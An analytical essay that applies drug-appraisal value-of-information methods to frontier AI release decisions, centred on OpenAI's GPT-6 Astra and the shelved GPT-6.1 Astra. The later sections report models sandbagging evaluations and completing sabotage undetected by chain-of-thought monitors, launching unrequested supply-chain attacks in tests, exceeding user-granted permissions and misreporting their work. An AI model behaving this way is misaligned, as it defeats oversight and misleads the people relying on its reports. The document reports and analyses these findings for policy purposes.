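# Applying Health Technology Assessment's Value-of-Information Methods to Decisions on Frontier AI

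## How drug appraisal chooses between adopting a treatment and studying it

Health technology assessment (HTA) is the appraisal of treatments, devices and tests to advise a health system on whether to pay for and use them. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) does this, and Australia and Canada have similar bodies. Appraisers increasingly have to give their advice around the time a drug is licensed, when there is the least evidence about it. If they approve a drug that later disappoints, the health system spends money that would have done more good elsewhere. If they refuse one that works, patients go without it. They can also wait for another trial, but trials cost money, and patients who fall ill in the meantime get whatever the health system already offers.

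Value-of-information analysis estimates how much the extra trial is worth. The value of information is the expected gain from making a decision after learning something rather than before. Health economists have built a working method around it, with its own categories of recommendation.

Developers of frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable of their time, face a similar choice. They can release a model to everyone, release it to a few users while testing continues, or hold it back until testing is done. Economists devised the drug-appraisal method with hospitals in mind. No published work seems to have applied the whole method to frontier models, so the comparisons in later sections are new analysis.

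### Health gained and health displaced

NICE counts health in quality-adjusted life-years, or QALYs. One QALY is one year of life in full health, or the equivalent in longer, less healthy life. To measure quality of life, NICE prefers the EQ-5D, a short questionnaire in which people rate their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. As NICE explains, a mathematical model based on the general public's judgements of different health states turns the answers into a single number, the utility value. Full health scores 1 and death scores 0, so two extra years of life at a utility of 0.7 count as 1.4 QALYs.

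The cost-effectiveness threshold is the amount NICE will normally let the National Health Service (NHS) pay for one extra QALY. NICE now uses a range of £25,000 to £35,000, up from £20,000 to £30,000. NICE announced the change on 1 December 2025, as the UK struck a trade deal with the United States, and it was the first formal increase since NICE began work in 1999, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States*. The new range covers only technology appraisals, the programme that handles most medicines. The range for ultra-rare disease treatments is £100,000 to £300,000.

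A threshold is needed because a health system with limited resources pays for a new drug by giving something else up. Net health effect is the health a technology adds, minus the health lost because its cost displaces other care:

net health effect = QALYs gained − (extra cost ÷ threshold)

Suppose a drug costs the NHS £10,000 more per patient than the present treatment. At £25,000 per QALY, that money would have bought 0.4 QALYs for other patients. If the drug adds 0.5 QALYs, its net health effect is +0.10 QALYs. If it adds only 0.35, the net effect is −0.05, because the patients who take it gain slightly less than other, unidentified patients lose.

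The formula is reliable only if the threshold is accurate. In *A Comprehensive Algorithm for Approval of Health Technologies*, Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2016) use the threshold to represent the health that extra spending is likely to displace. The government decided on the recent increase, and NICE describes the aim as supporting the life sciences sector and the broader economy. That aim gives no reason to think that a pound taken from other NHS care now displaces less health than it used to. The choice of threshold matters a good deal for marginal drugs. At the old lower limit of £20,000, the invented drug would displace 0.5 QALYs and only break even in its favourable case.

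### What a study is worth

Karl Claxton, a health economist at the University of York, argued in a 1999 article called *The Irrelevance of Inference* that appraisers should decide whether to adopt a drug separately from whether to pay for more research on it. Ordinary statistical practice treats a new drug as unproven until a trial shows a difference that chance would rarely produce. Claxton thought this was the wrong test for a health system, which has to treat its patients now and has no reason to favour a treatment because it is older. In his view, the system should adopt whichever treatment has the highest expected net benefit, however uncertain the estimate. While it waited for statistical significance, patients would get the treatment that looks worse on current evidence. Uncertainty should instead inform the decision about further research.

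The gain from removing all uncertainty before deciding is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI):

EVPI = E[ max over d of NB(d, θ) ] − max over d of E[ NB(d, θ) ]

Here d is the decision (such as approve or reject), θ stands for the facts not yet known, NB is net benefit, which here means net health effect, and E is the average over all possible values of θ. The right-hand term describes a decision made now, in which the committee works out the average net benefit of each option and picks the option with the highest. The left-hand term describes a decision made after learning θ, in which the committee picks the best option for each possible θ and the resulting net benefits are then averaged.

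Suppose the invented drug has a 0.6 probability of the good outcome (+0.10) and a 0.4 probability of the bad one (−0.05). Approving it now yields 0.6 × 0.10 − 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.04 QALYs per patient on average. Rejecting it yields zero, so a committee that must decide today should approve. A committee that knew the truth would approve in the good case and reject in the bad one, which yields 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06 on average. The EVPI is the difference, 0.02 QALYs per patient.

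Real studies leave some doubt. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the gain from one particular, imperfect study, and its formula differs in that the committee sees the study's result X, and not θ itself, before it chooses:

EVSI = E over X [ max over d of E[ NB(d, θ) | X ] ] − max over d of E[ NB(d, θ) ]

Both figures are per patient, so analysts multiply them by the number of future patients whose treatment the study's results could still change. That number excludes patients who start treatment before the results are available and those who fall ill after a newer drug has made the question irrelevant.

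If 100,000 patients will need treatment over the next ten years, the EVPI for the invented drug is 2,000 QALYs. No study of the drug can be worth more than that, or £50 million at £25,000 per QALY, and most are worth far less. A small trial that gives the right verdict 80% of the time, whether the drug's true net effect is positive or negative, has an EVSI of only 0.004 QALYs per patient, a fifth of the EVPI. A trial that is right 70% of the time has an EVSI of zero, because the drug's expected net effect would still be slightly positive after a bad result and the committee would approve it anyway.

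### Four recommendations and seven questions

Claxton's separation of the two decisions works as long as adoption leaves the research possible and NICE can reverse an approval at no cost. Often neither condition holds. Doctors and patients may refuse to join a randomized trial of a drug that is already available, and hospitals may have spent money on the treatment that they cannot recover. *Informing a decision framework* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2012) works out what a committee should do then, and the 2016 paper is a shorter version of that report.

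The committee has four possible recommendations. It can approve the technology for routine use or reject it, in both cases without calling for research. It can recommend approval with research, where the NHS uses the technology routinely while a study runs and NICE reviews the decision afterwards. It can also recommend the technology only in research, where patients can have it only inside a study until the evidence is available.

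Seven questions lead to one of the four:

1. Does the technology have a positive expected net health effect on present evidence?
2. Would approval commit significant irrecoverable costs?
3. Does more research look worthwhile at all?
4. Could researchers carry out the study if NICE approved the technology? (For a technology with a negative expected effect, could they do it without approval?)
5. Will other uncertainties settle with time, such as a coming price cut or a rival product?
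6. Do the benefits of the research exceed its costs?
7. Do the benefits of approving now exceed what approval gives up?

EVPI helps with question 3. When a drug has large, well-proven benefits at a modest price, EVPI will be close to zero, and the committee can approve the drug without going through the remaining questions. Question 6 needs the EVSI of a study that someone would actually run, with a realistic estimate of how long it would take. *Uncertainty, evidence and irrecoverable costs*, a 2011 working paper by Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, suggested that NICE's committees routinely consider the first five questions and go on to the last two only when research looks like a realistic option, with advice from a separate panel of researchers.

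Irrecoverable costs, the least familiar item on the list, are costs that approval commits and that nobody can get back if NICE later withdraws the approval. For example, appraisers normally spread the price of a scanner over all the patients likely to use it during its working life. If NICE withdraws approval halfway through, the share assigned to later patients is lost. A subtler form arises because most new treatments initially cost more than the health they bring is worth, and make up the loss over years. A patient with a chronic disease can often wait to start until the evidence is clearer, which lets the health system avoid the early loss, but the decision to treat an acute illness cannot wait. All this assumes that NICE can withdraw an approval, even if it cannot recover every cost. The drug literature has little reason to consider the extreme case of an AI release that nobody can recall.

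The 2012 report identifies 35 ways that answers to the seven questions can lead to a recommendation. Plain approval requires a positive expected net health effect, but a positive effect doesn't guarantee it. A treatment with a negative effect can still receive any other recommendation. For example, NICE might choose approval with research for a drug that looks slightly poor value if the missing evidence concerns rare side effects that only show up in wide use, and if that evidence is worth more than the health lost in getting it.

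An "only in research" recommendation can similarly be right for a drug that looks like good value. One reason is that approval may make the necessary trial impossible, so the committee has to weigh the benefit to present patients of early access against the benefit to future patients of a better-informed choice. The other reason is that adopting the drug may involve costs that can't be recovered. Even if the trial could run alongside routine use, it may then be better to wait for the result, because waiting avoids committing those costs and keeps the option of approving later.

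### The invented drug, worked through

The drug in the earlier example has 100,000 future patients, 10,000 a year for ten years. Suppose a two-year trial would settle the question completely and cost £5 million, the equivalent of 200 QALYs. For simplicity, this example ignores discounting and the small number of patients in the trial.

Approving the drug now and doing no research yields 100,000 × 0.04 = 4,000 QALYs. With approval plus research, the 20,000 patients of the first two years gain an average of 0.04 each, or 800 in total. For the remaining 80,000, NICE knows whether the drug is good and keeps it only if it is, which gives 80,000 × 0.06 = 4,800. After subtracting 200 for the trial, the total is 5,400. An "only in research" decision loses the 800 from the first two years, which leaves 4,600.

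If approval, whenever it comes, also commits the NHS to spending £75 million on clinics and staff training that would be useless without the drug, this irrecoverable cost is equivalent to 3,000 QALYs. Both kinds of immediate approval incur it for certain. Under an "only in research" decision, the NHS pays it only if the trial turns out well, which has a probability of 0.6, so the expected cost is 1,800 QALYs.

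| Recommendation | No irrecoverable cost (QALYs) | 3,000 QALYs committed by each approval |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Approval with research | 5,400 | 2,400 |
| Only in research | 4,600 | 2,800 |
| Reject | 0 | 0 |

Approval with research is the best choice in the left-hand column. In the right-hand column, the best choice is use only in research, although the drug still has a positive expected effect and the trial could still run alongside routine use. The best choice changes when the irrecoverable cost reaches 2,000 QALYs. Below that, the 800 QALYs that early patients gain outweigh the 40% risk of wasting the money.

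The left-hand column also covers the other route, where approval would make the trial impossible. Approval with research would then be unavailable, leaving a choice between 4,000 for approving and 4,600 for only in research. Waiting is again better, this time without any irrecoverable costs.

The best decision also depends on the drug's price. On average the drug adds 0.44 QALYs, so at £25,000 per QALY it is good value at any extra cost up to £11,000 per patient. But the trial remains worth running until the extra cost falls to about £8,900. Below that, even the bad outcome does so little net harm that finding out is not worth 200 QALYs, and NICE should approve the drug. The 2011 paper shows that, in general, the price at which approval becomes better than an only-in-research decision is always lower than the price at which a drug first looks cost-effective on average. A company facing a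 predictable only-in-research policy can therefore accept restricted sales at a high price, cut the price, or run the trial earlier so that the evidence is ready at launch. A treatment that might do serious harm can deserve rejection or an only-in-research decision even when it is free.

Many doctors would raise an objection that the numbers don't reflect. Under only in research, patients outside the trial may miss a treatment that is almost certainly better than what they get, because the doubt is about whether it is better by enough to justify its cost. Research ethics committees usually expect real uncertainty about which treatment works better before they allow a randomized trial. Claxton and colleagues reply in the 2012 report that NICE already turns down promising drugs with weak evidence for the sake of future patients, and that compared with rejection, an only-in-research recommendation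 makes some patients better off and nobody worse off. They accept that some patients do lose compared with approval. They also concede what they call the bird-in-the-hand argument, that the gains from early access are near and fairly sure, while the gains from research depend on somebody finishing the study. That seems to be the strongest point against the method.

### What NICE has actually done

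The 2012 report reviewed all 184 NICE technology appraisals up to January 2010 and found research conditions in the final guidance of 29 (16%). Of these, 25 were "only in research" and four were "approval with research", a category that NICE did not formally have. Research conditions appeared in 47% of the guidance on surgical and therapeutic procedures, 27% of the guidance on devices and 11% of the guidance on drugs. The same group also covered the subject in a journal article, *When Does NICE Recommend the Use of Health Technologies* (Longworth, Youn and colleagues, 2013).

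NICE's committees had judged 23 of the 25 only-in-research technologies not to be cost-effective, and the reviewers thought some of these recommendations amounted to a "polite no". The other two technologies, a new laboratory method for cervical screening and computerised cognitive behavioural therapy, fit the theory better. Both were probably good value, but NICE asked for pilot projects before a national launch. Both would have needed a good deal of new training or infrastructure, so irrecoverable costs would have mattered.

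The reviewers found no guidance document from the two committees that estimated irrecoverable costs or recorded any discussion of them, though such costs may still have influenced the decisions. They also found nothing in the committees' reported considerations that weighed the costs of research against its benefits, whether by formal value-of-information analysis or by judgement. Supporting papers may contain such an analysis, but on the published record, none of the 29 recommendations was based on formal value-of-information analysis. The York group also reworked four existing appraisals, including one of the heart drug clopidogrel, to see whether committees could answer the seven questions from the information they already had, and where further analysis would help.

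Committees also rarely considered whether anyone would carry out the research they asked for. An exception was the committee on bortezomib, a cancer drug, which dropped its draft research condition when it learned that nobody planned further studies. By January 2010 NICE had revisited ten of the appraisals with research conditions. New evidence on the open question had appeared for seven, and NICE lifted the condition for four of those. The reviewers could not tell whether NICE's recommendation had caused any of the studies.

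Newer figures point to a large shift from withholding drugs during research to supplying them while research continues. Pijeira Perez and Hughes (2025), in *Pharmaceutical Technologies Conditionally Approved*, counted drug appraisals from March 2000 to September 2022 and found 13 "only in research" recommendations and 41 "only with research", the newer name for approval on condition that evidence follows. Their definitions differ from the earlier review's and they left out devices, so the two counts are not exactly comparable, but the shift is clear. Rare-disease drugs show the same pattern. *Approaches used to model patient and carer health-related quality of life* covers 111 uses of these drugs, of which NICE put one under only in research and 13 under the Cancer Drugs Fund or managed access agreements, which pay for a drug while data are collected.

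Companies often don't produce the evidence that NICE requests. Of the 54 conditional recommendations that Pijeira Perez and Hughes found in standard appraisals, companies had brought new evidence back to NICE for 16. Only six of the 16 met NICE's request in full (two of nine under "only in research" and four of seven under "only with research"). Most of the returned evidence also carried a moderate, serious or unclear risk of bias. Some of the other 38 recommendations may be recent, with studies still running. But the calculation for the invented drug assumed that, under approval with research, the trial would report on time and settle the matter. If there is instead a one-in-two chance that the trial never reports, and its cost stays the same, the advantage over plain approval falls from 1,400 QALYs to 600.

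NICE has little power to change this. It could threaten to withdraw approval if a drug's maker neglects the promised study, but the evidence at review would be the same as when NICE approved the drug, and new patients would be denied a drug that earlier patients had received on the same grounds. The York group found that people considered the threat neither ethical nor credible, and recommended contracts with enforceable penalties instead.

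### Medical AI: software that reads scans

Since 2022 NICE has had a quicker route for devices and software, called early value assessment. Committees on this route do not have to reach a fully informed view on whether a product is cost-effective. According to *Early health technology assessment*, an article written from an assessment agency's point of view, they judge whether its benefits plausibly outweigh its harms, and if so they recommend it on condition that more evidence follows. Each assessment comes with a plan that sets out the missing evidence and how to get it. In terms of the seven questions, NICE has relaxed the first and made research a standard part of approval. It has also given up the estimate of net health effect needed to calculate EVPI.

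In August 2023, NICE published draft guidance that would let hospitals use nine AI tools for contouring, the slow job of outlining a tumour and the organs around it on a scan before radiotherapy. A trained professional would have to check every outline and edit it as needed before it was used to plan treatment, as the Society of Radiographers' *AI can be used to speed up radiotherapy treatment planning* (2023) reported. Early evidence suggested the tools saved time even with the checking included. The draft allowed three years of use while the developers collected data on how many edits the outlines needed, errors, the time saved and the effect on radiation dose, according to pharmaphorum's *AI can be used to speed up radiotherapy planning, says NICE*. NICE issued the final guidance on 27 September 2023, together with an evidence generation plan.

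NICE called for more research on software that helps clinicians spot possible lung cancer on chest X-rays requested by GPs. Under its guidance, which now lists 13 such products, hospitals should not use them for clinical decisions until there is more evidence. Any new access must be funded by companies, research or other non-core sources. Centres that already had the software could keep it, but only under a proper evaluation and with a clinician reviewing every image. NICE's main reason was that nobody had compared clinicians' accuracy with and without the software in this group of patients. Mistakes could lead to missed cancers, or to unnecessary CT scans and anxiety, and the software might also increase reading time.

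NICE did not explain the difference between the two cases in value-of-information terms, but the seven questions account for most of it. The professional who has to approve a contour can see when it is bad, and routine use produces the data NICE wanted, such as the number of edits. Research is therefore possible alongside approval, and a mistaken approval would do little harm in the meantime. A clinician who trusts the X-ray software will not see a nodule it misses, and the missing evidence is a comparison with clinicians working without the software. It was also unknown whether the expected net health effect of the X-ray tools was positive or negative, whereas early evidence for contouring suggested a gain.

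Later decisions have mostly followed the contouring pattern. NICE allowed the use of four tools for finding fractures on urgent-care X-rays during two years of evidence gathering, if the medicines and devices regulator approves them, according to Healthcare Management's *NICE publishes guidance on use of AI*. In 2026 draft guidance, a NICE committee recommended five AI tools for detecting prostate cancer, according to Healthcare Today's *NICE recommends AI tools to help spot prostate cancer* (2026).

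NICE's chest X-ray guidance has a new reference number, but as of May 2026 its recommendations were unchanged. In June 2023 the government separately announced a £21 million fund for AI diagnostics, with chest X-rays as one focus and evaluations in the winning hospitals to fill the gaps NICE had listed. On 10 June 2026 it promised money for chest X-ray AI in every NHS trust by 2029, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* (2026). In effect, ministers have chosen approval with research, or possibly plain approval, for software that NICE had wanted used only in research. The comparison with unaided clinicians will become harder to make as more hospitals install it.

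## The limited release of GPT-6 Astra and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but withheld its most dangerous abilities from almost everyone, and it cancelled the release of its next frontier model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Both decisions resemble a drug committee's choice among its four recommendations, although OpenAI doesn't use the language of drug appraisal.

### From a suspected danger to a limited release

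OpenAI rates its models under its Preparedness Framework, which sets capability thresholds, or levels of dangerous ability at which the company has said it will add safeguards or hold back a model. In cybersecurity, the threshold above High is Critical. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a broad goal.

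On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra, a model it was still developing. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and promised that government agencies and safety organisations would test the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that by 10 August OpenAI had also said it would eventually release Astra.

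OpenAI already had reason to be nervous. In July, during a cybersecurity test, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI then paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It restarted its largest paused run on 28 August.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the problems in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. All 20 had become public between June and August. While working on them, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In an expert-led assessment, it also built a web page that broke out of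 a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer running it.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. A limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were to get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The released version can review code for security problems and help fix them. It refuses to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a working demonstration that an attacker could use a flaw, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*. Only a small group of testers got help with advanced security work. OpenAI planned to extend that help later through Daybreak Blue, part of its programme for people who defend computer systems.

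### Astra and the seven questions

OpenAI said that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to release Astra. It did not say whether the model does more good than harm on present evidence. In its announcements it described the benefits in general terms and estimated neither benefits nor harms in any unit, so nobody can work out a net effect from them. Most of its figures describe how its models behave in tests. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, in which an attacker tries to get round a model's rules, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. That gap probably overstates Astra's advantage. OpenAI cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it wrote the fixed set of jailbreak prompts to defeat its earlier models, so low scores for those models are to be expected.

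OpenAI said little about irrecoverable costs and did not estimate how much damage misuse could do before it noticed and acted. Astra runs on OpenAI's own servers, so the company can tighten its limits or switch it off. The 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, another hosted model, showed that this is possible. But anyone who had used Astra to find a flaw would still know about it after a shutdown. Thieves who had copied the model's parameters would also still have them, which is one reason OpenAI encrypted its saved copies of Astra.

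More research clearly looked worthwhile, and the best evidence for this came from OpenAI. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without detection, and it sometimes got through sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI pointed out that it had instructed the model to do this, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol overall. It promised to keep investigating but did not say what finding would make it restrict the model.

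Whether that research could go ahead after release depends on the version released. Ordinary use of the restricted version produces useful data, because OpenAI monitors all external use in which Astra operates tools, and a team on call around the clock deals with new jailbreaks. General release of the full capability would be a poor experiment, because OpenAI could watch the defenders, who identify themselves, but attackers would hide their activity, and the people they harmed would never have agreed to take part. Tests with the safeguards switched off require a closed setting.

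Some of the uncertainty would shrink with time whatever OpenAI did, as software makers patched their flaws and companies agreed on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. OpenAI gave no date by which it expected defenders to have caught up. The bigger change was the arrival of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, 75 days after the release. A study of GPT-6 Astra is worth less if the model leads its range for such a short time. But a developer can probably learn more about its next model from findings about the current one than a doctor can learn about one drug from findings about another.

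Among the costs of research, OpenAI mentioned the "significant compute cost" of monitoring but gave no figure. It also warned that the checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work by defenders. It did not estimate what monitoring was likely to find, so those costs cannot be weighed against the expected benefits.

The last question is whether releasing now gains more than it gives up. OpenAI released the model 27 days after its first warning and described in detail what it had done to the safeguards in that time. It did not explain why a further month would have achieved less. By 10 August it had committed to an eventual release, so it seems to have been choosing only the date and the terms.

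### One model, two recommendations

Most customers received a version that amounts to approval with research, because they use it routinely while OpenAI monitors it, and OpenAI said it would keep adjusting the safeguards. The full cybersecurity capability looks more like a case of use only in research, because access was limited to a small group of testers.

Splitting one product in this way makes sense under the seven questions. A customer who wants a spreadsheet or a code review gets most of what Astra offers even if it can't write exploits, so withholding that ability removes much of the possible harm with little loss to most users. Drug appraisers do something similar when they recommend a drug for a smaller group of patients than its licence covers.

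That comparison also suggests that the testers' access could be read as approval of Astra for a narrow group, if OpenAI was confident that vetted defenders would do more good than harm with the full capability. The plan to widen access through Daybreak Blue "to support defensive use" fits this reading, because its purpose is use and OpenAI did not make it conditional on any finding. "Only in research" still describes the first stage better, though the stage fits that category loosely.

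### What the evidence gathering produced

On 28 September the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported on simulated attacks by a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (misuse filters) switched off. In 29.2% of runs the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software the target relies on. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets were outside the assigned task. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

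OpenAI's own test had ranked the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI gave them the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face break-in and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Both results can be right, because Astra may behave well in situations like the one OpenAI had in mind and worse in situations OpenAI had not foreseen. On 9 September, before the institute reported, OpenAI had already revised its system card to explain how the planted-target test related to training, and to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

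Whether the institute's result counts as evidence gathered under approval is less clear. The institute tested a pre-release version, so OpenAI may have known some or all of the result when it released Astra. The card's change log records no new limit on Astra in the days around the report. Its 29 September entry adds an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. By comparison, a company that wanted the NHS to use a drug for a new condition would normally need a new appraisal.

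### GPT-6.1 Astra: rejected, or kept for research?

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said this was because the model did not stay within the tasks and permissions users had given it and did not always tell them truthfully what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe.

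The model also improved on OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at finishing demanding jobs without help, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal interview with Jain. She described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from being lazy when it meets an obstacle. A drug committee would have asked whether the gains outweighed the faults. OpenAI seems to have used a minimum standard instead, so that no gain in capability could make up for falling below it.

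The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra could be seen as an only-in-research decision. Jain said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but that it has "an extremely high bar" for those it ships to users, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. A model can therefore fail the test for release and still be available to the company's own researchers. But an only-in-research recommendation needs a study that could end in approval, and OpenAI announced none for GPT-6.1 Astra. It said that it would work on the safety of future models instead, so the decision looks more like a rejection.

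On 26 October, OpenAI published a safety card for another 6.1 model, in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). On 17 November, 50 days after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, it released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that in the meantime OpenAI had paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

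GPT-6.2 Astra was better at exploiting software flaws than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had restricted in September. In an internal test on recent flaws in V8 and Chrome, it ran code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). In September OpenAI had said that its launch safeguards caused more friction than it ultimately intended, but it responded to the new model's abilities by tightening the default limits. It admitted that this obstructs some legitimate research, and that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. OpenAI also shrank the group of users who get fewer refusals. At launch it planned to include only people it had separately approved for an access level called Daybreak Red, according to a system card passage quoted in thezvi's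 *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

The new model also shared one of GPT-6.1 Astra's faults. Infobae reports that, when describing their work, both 6.2 models omit obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI released them anyway and said it was investigating the cause. It may have thought the fault milder this time, or cared more about whether the models stayed within their permissions, since both did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. Neither Rai nor Reporter.gr gives scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, so an outsider can't tell which difference mattered.

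Within a week OpenAI was also giving paying subscribers a version of GPT-6.2 for everyday chat. OpenAI rates that version Critical in cybersecurity too, according to Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*.

### What a drug agreement would have added

A health system that pays for a drug while a study is still running normally agrees with the company on what the study must find out, how and by when, who will fund it, and who will review the results. NICE's 2023 guidance on AI tools that outline tumours is a convenient comparison because it also concerns software.

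| Term | NICE and the contouring tools | OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Stated question | Edits needed, errors, time saved, effect on radiation dose | Open doubts listed, none tied to the terms of release |
| Study design | An evidence generation plan | Detailed designs for tests before release, none announced for afterwards |
| End date | Three years in the draft | None |
| Payer | Developers collect the data | OpenAI pays for its own monitoring |
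| Review committee | NICE | OpenAI itself |

OpenAI met one of the five terms in full, by paying for its own monitoring, and met two in part. The missing end date probably matters most, because without one a temporary restriction can last indefinitely or end without explanation.

Drug companies often fail to produce the evidence that NICE formally requests, though, so this does not show that OpenAI did worse than they do. Because software can be tested quickly, outsiders could read a critical government test of Astra within four weeks of its release and had new figures on its ability to attack within eleven weeks, even without an agreement. A formal agreement would have specified in advance which results would count and had somebody other than OpenAI judge them.

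In April 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, for defensive security work under a scheme called Project Glasswing. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) likens OpenAI's release to this one, but OpenAI restricted one set of abilities. Anthropic restricted the whole model, which was simpler but also denied the public abilities unrelated to hacking.

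Mythos Preview also differs from an only-in-research drug in who benefits. Patients outside a drug trial gain nothing until the results come in. But if an organisation such as Mozilla, which used Mythos, fixes a flaw that the model finds in its Firefox browser, everyone with the browser is safer at once. Outsiders therefore lose less from restricted access than the drug comparison suggests, at least for widely used software. Owners of obscure systems that no participant examines don't get this protection.

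### When a result cannot change the decision

Like the weaker trial of the hypothetical drug, a safety test that cannot change a developer's decision has an EVSI of zero, however accurate it is.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to the Preparedness Framework, used to include a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Under the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

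This lowers the value of testing, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. Going ahead is worth 10 units if the model is safe and −50 if it is dangerous, and stopping is worth 0. Going ahead without a test is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. With a perfect test that the developer always obeys, the average is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the test is worth 5. Now suppose the developer will obey a bad result only if it has a clear lead, and that its chance of having a lead is 30% whatever the test finds. The test is then worth 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. If the developer is sure it will have no lead, the test is worth nothing to this decision.

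Anthropic could fairly answer that the −50 is misleading when a rival is close behind. If the rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, the harm will happen whether or not Anthropic stops, so the test never had any value for the decision to pause. On this view, the new wording only makes explicit what was already true. The argument assumes that the second dangerous model adds no harm to the first, which seems unlikely if each developer could separately cause an accident. It also assumes that a pause would not influence the rival. And Anthropic itself would judge whether it has a significant lead, when it would have strong commercial reasons to decide that it does not.

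Smaller decisions can still depend on test results. OpenAI tightened what GPT-6.2 refuses after its tests showed that the model resisted jailbreaks less well. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for faults unrelated to the Critical cybersecurity threshold. A test can affect a decision without a written pledge, but outsiders then can't know beforehand whether it will.

### Who could issue the ruling

NICE can restrict a drug to research because the NHS pays for most treatment in England and acts on NICE's advice. The company that makes the drug has no vote. OpenAI made Astra, was the main source of evidence about it, and decided whether and how to release it. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion when it released GPT-6.2 Astra, a few days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. Nothing shows that this swayed the decision, but a drug committee would not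 let anyone with such an interest vote.

Governments can already refuse to buy an AI model for their own use, much as NICE can refuse a drug for the NHS. The Pentagon bans Mythos and reaffirmed the ban on 3 September, according to Semafor. That ban covers only the Pentagon's own use, whereas a refusal by NICE keeps a drug from most patients in England because the NHS is the main customer for medicines there.

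Executive Order 14409 gives the United States government up to 30 days to review a model. That is about as long as OpenAI held Astra back after its first warning, and long enough to measure what a model can do. It is too short to learn much about how people use a model, and OpenAI took 50 days to get from shelving one Astra model to releasing another. Unlike an only-in-research ruling, which lasts until the evidence arrives, the review ends on schedule even if the evidence is still missing. Developers can object that 30 days is a long delay when a successor appears after 75. A later president could also revoke the order.

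Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body that could supply much of what the Astra release lacked, starting with agreed questions and study designs, so that a developer and an outside tester would no longer publish opposite rankings from tests that nobody can compare. Keeping the standards current would be difficult. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, and OpenAI had to write a replacement within weeks because it no longer trusted the result. A standards body also cannot stop a release unless a law or a large buyer requires developers to meet its standards.

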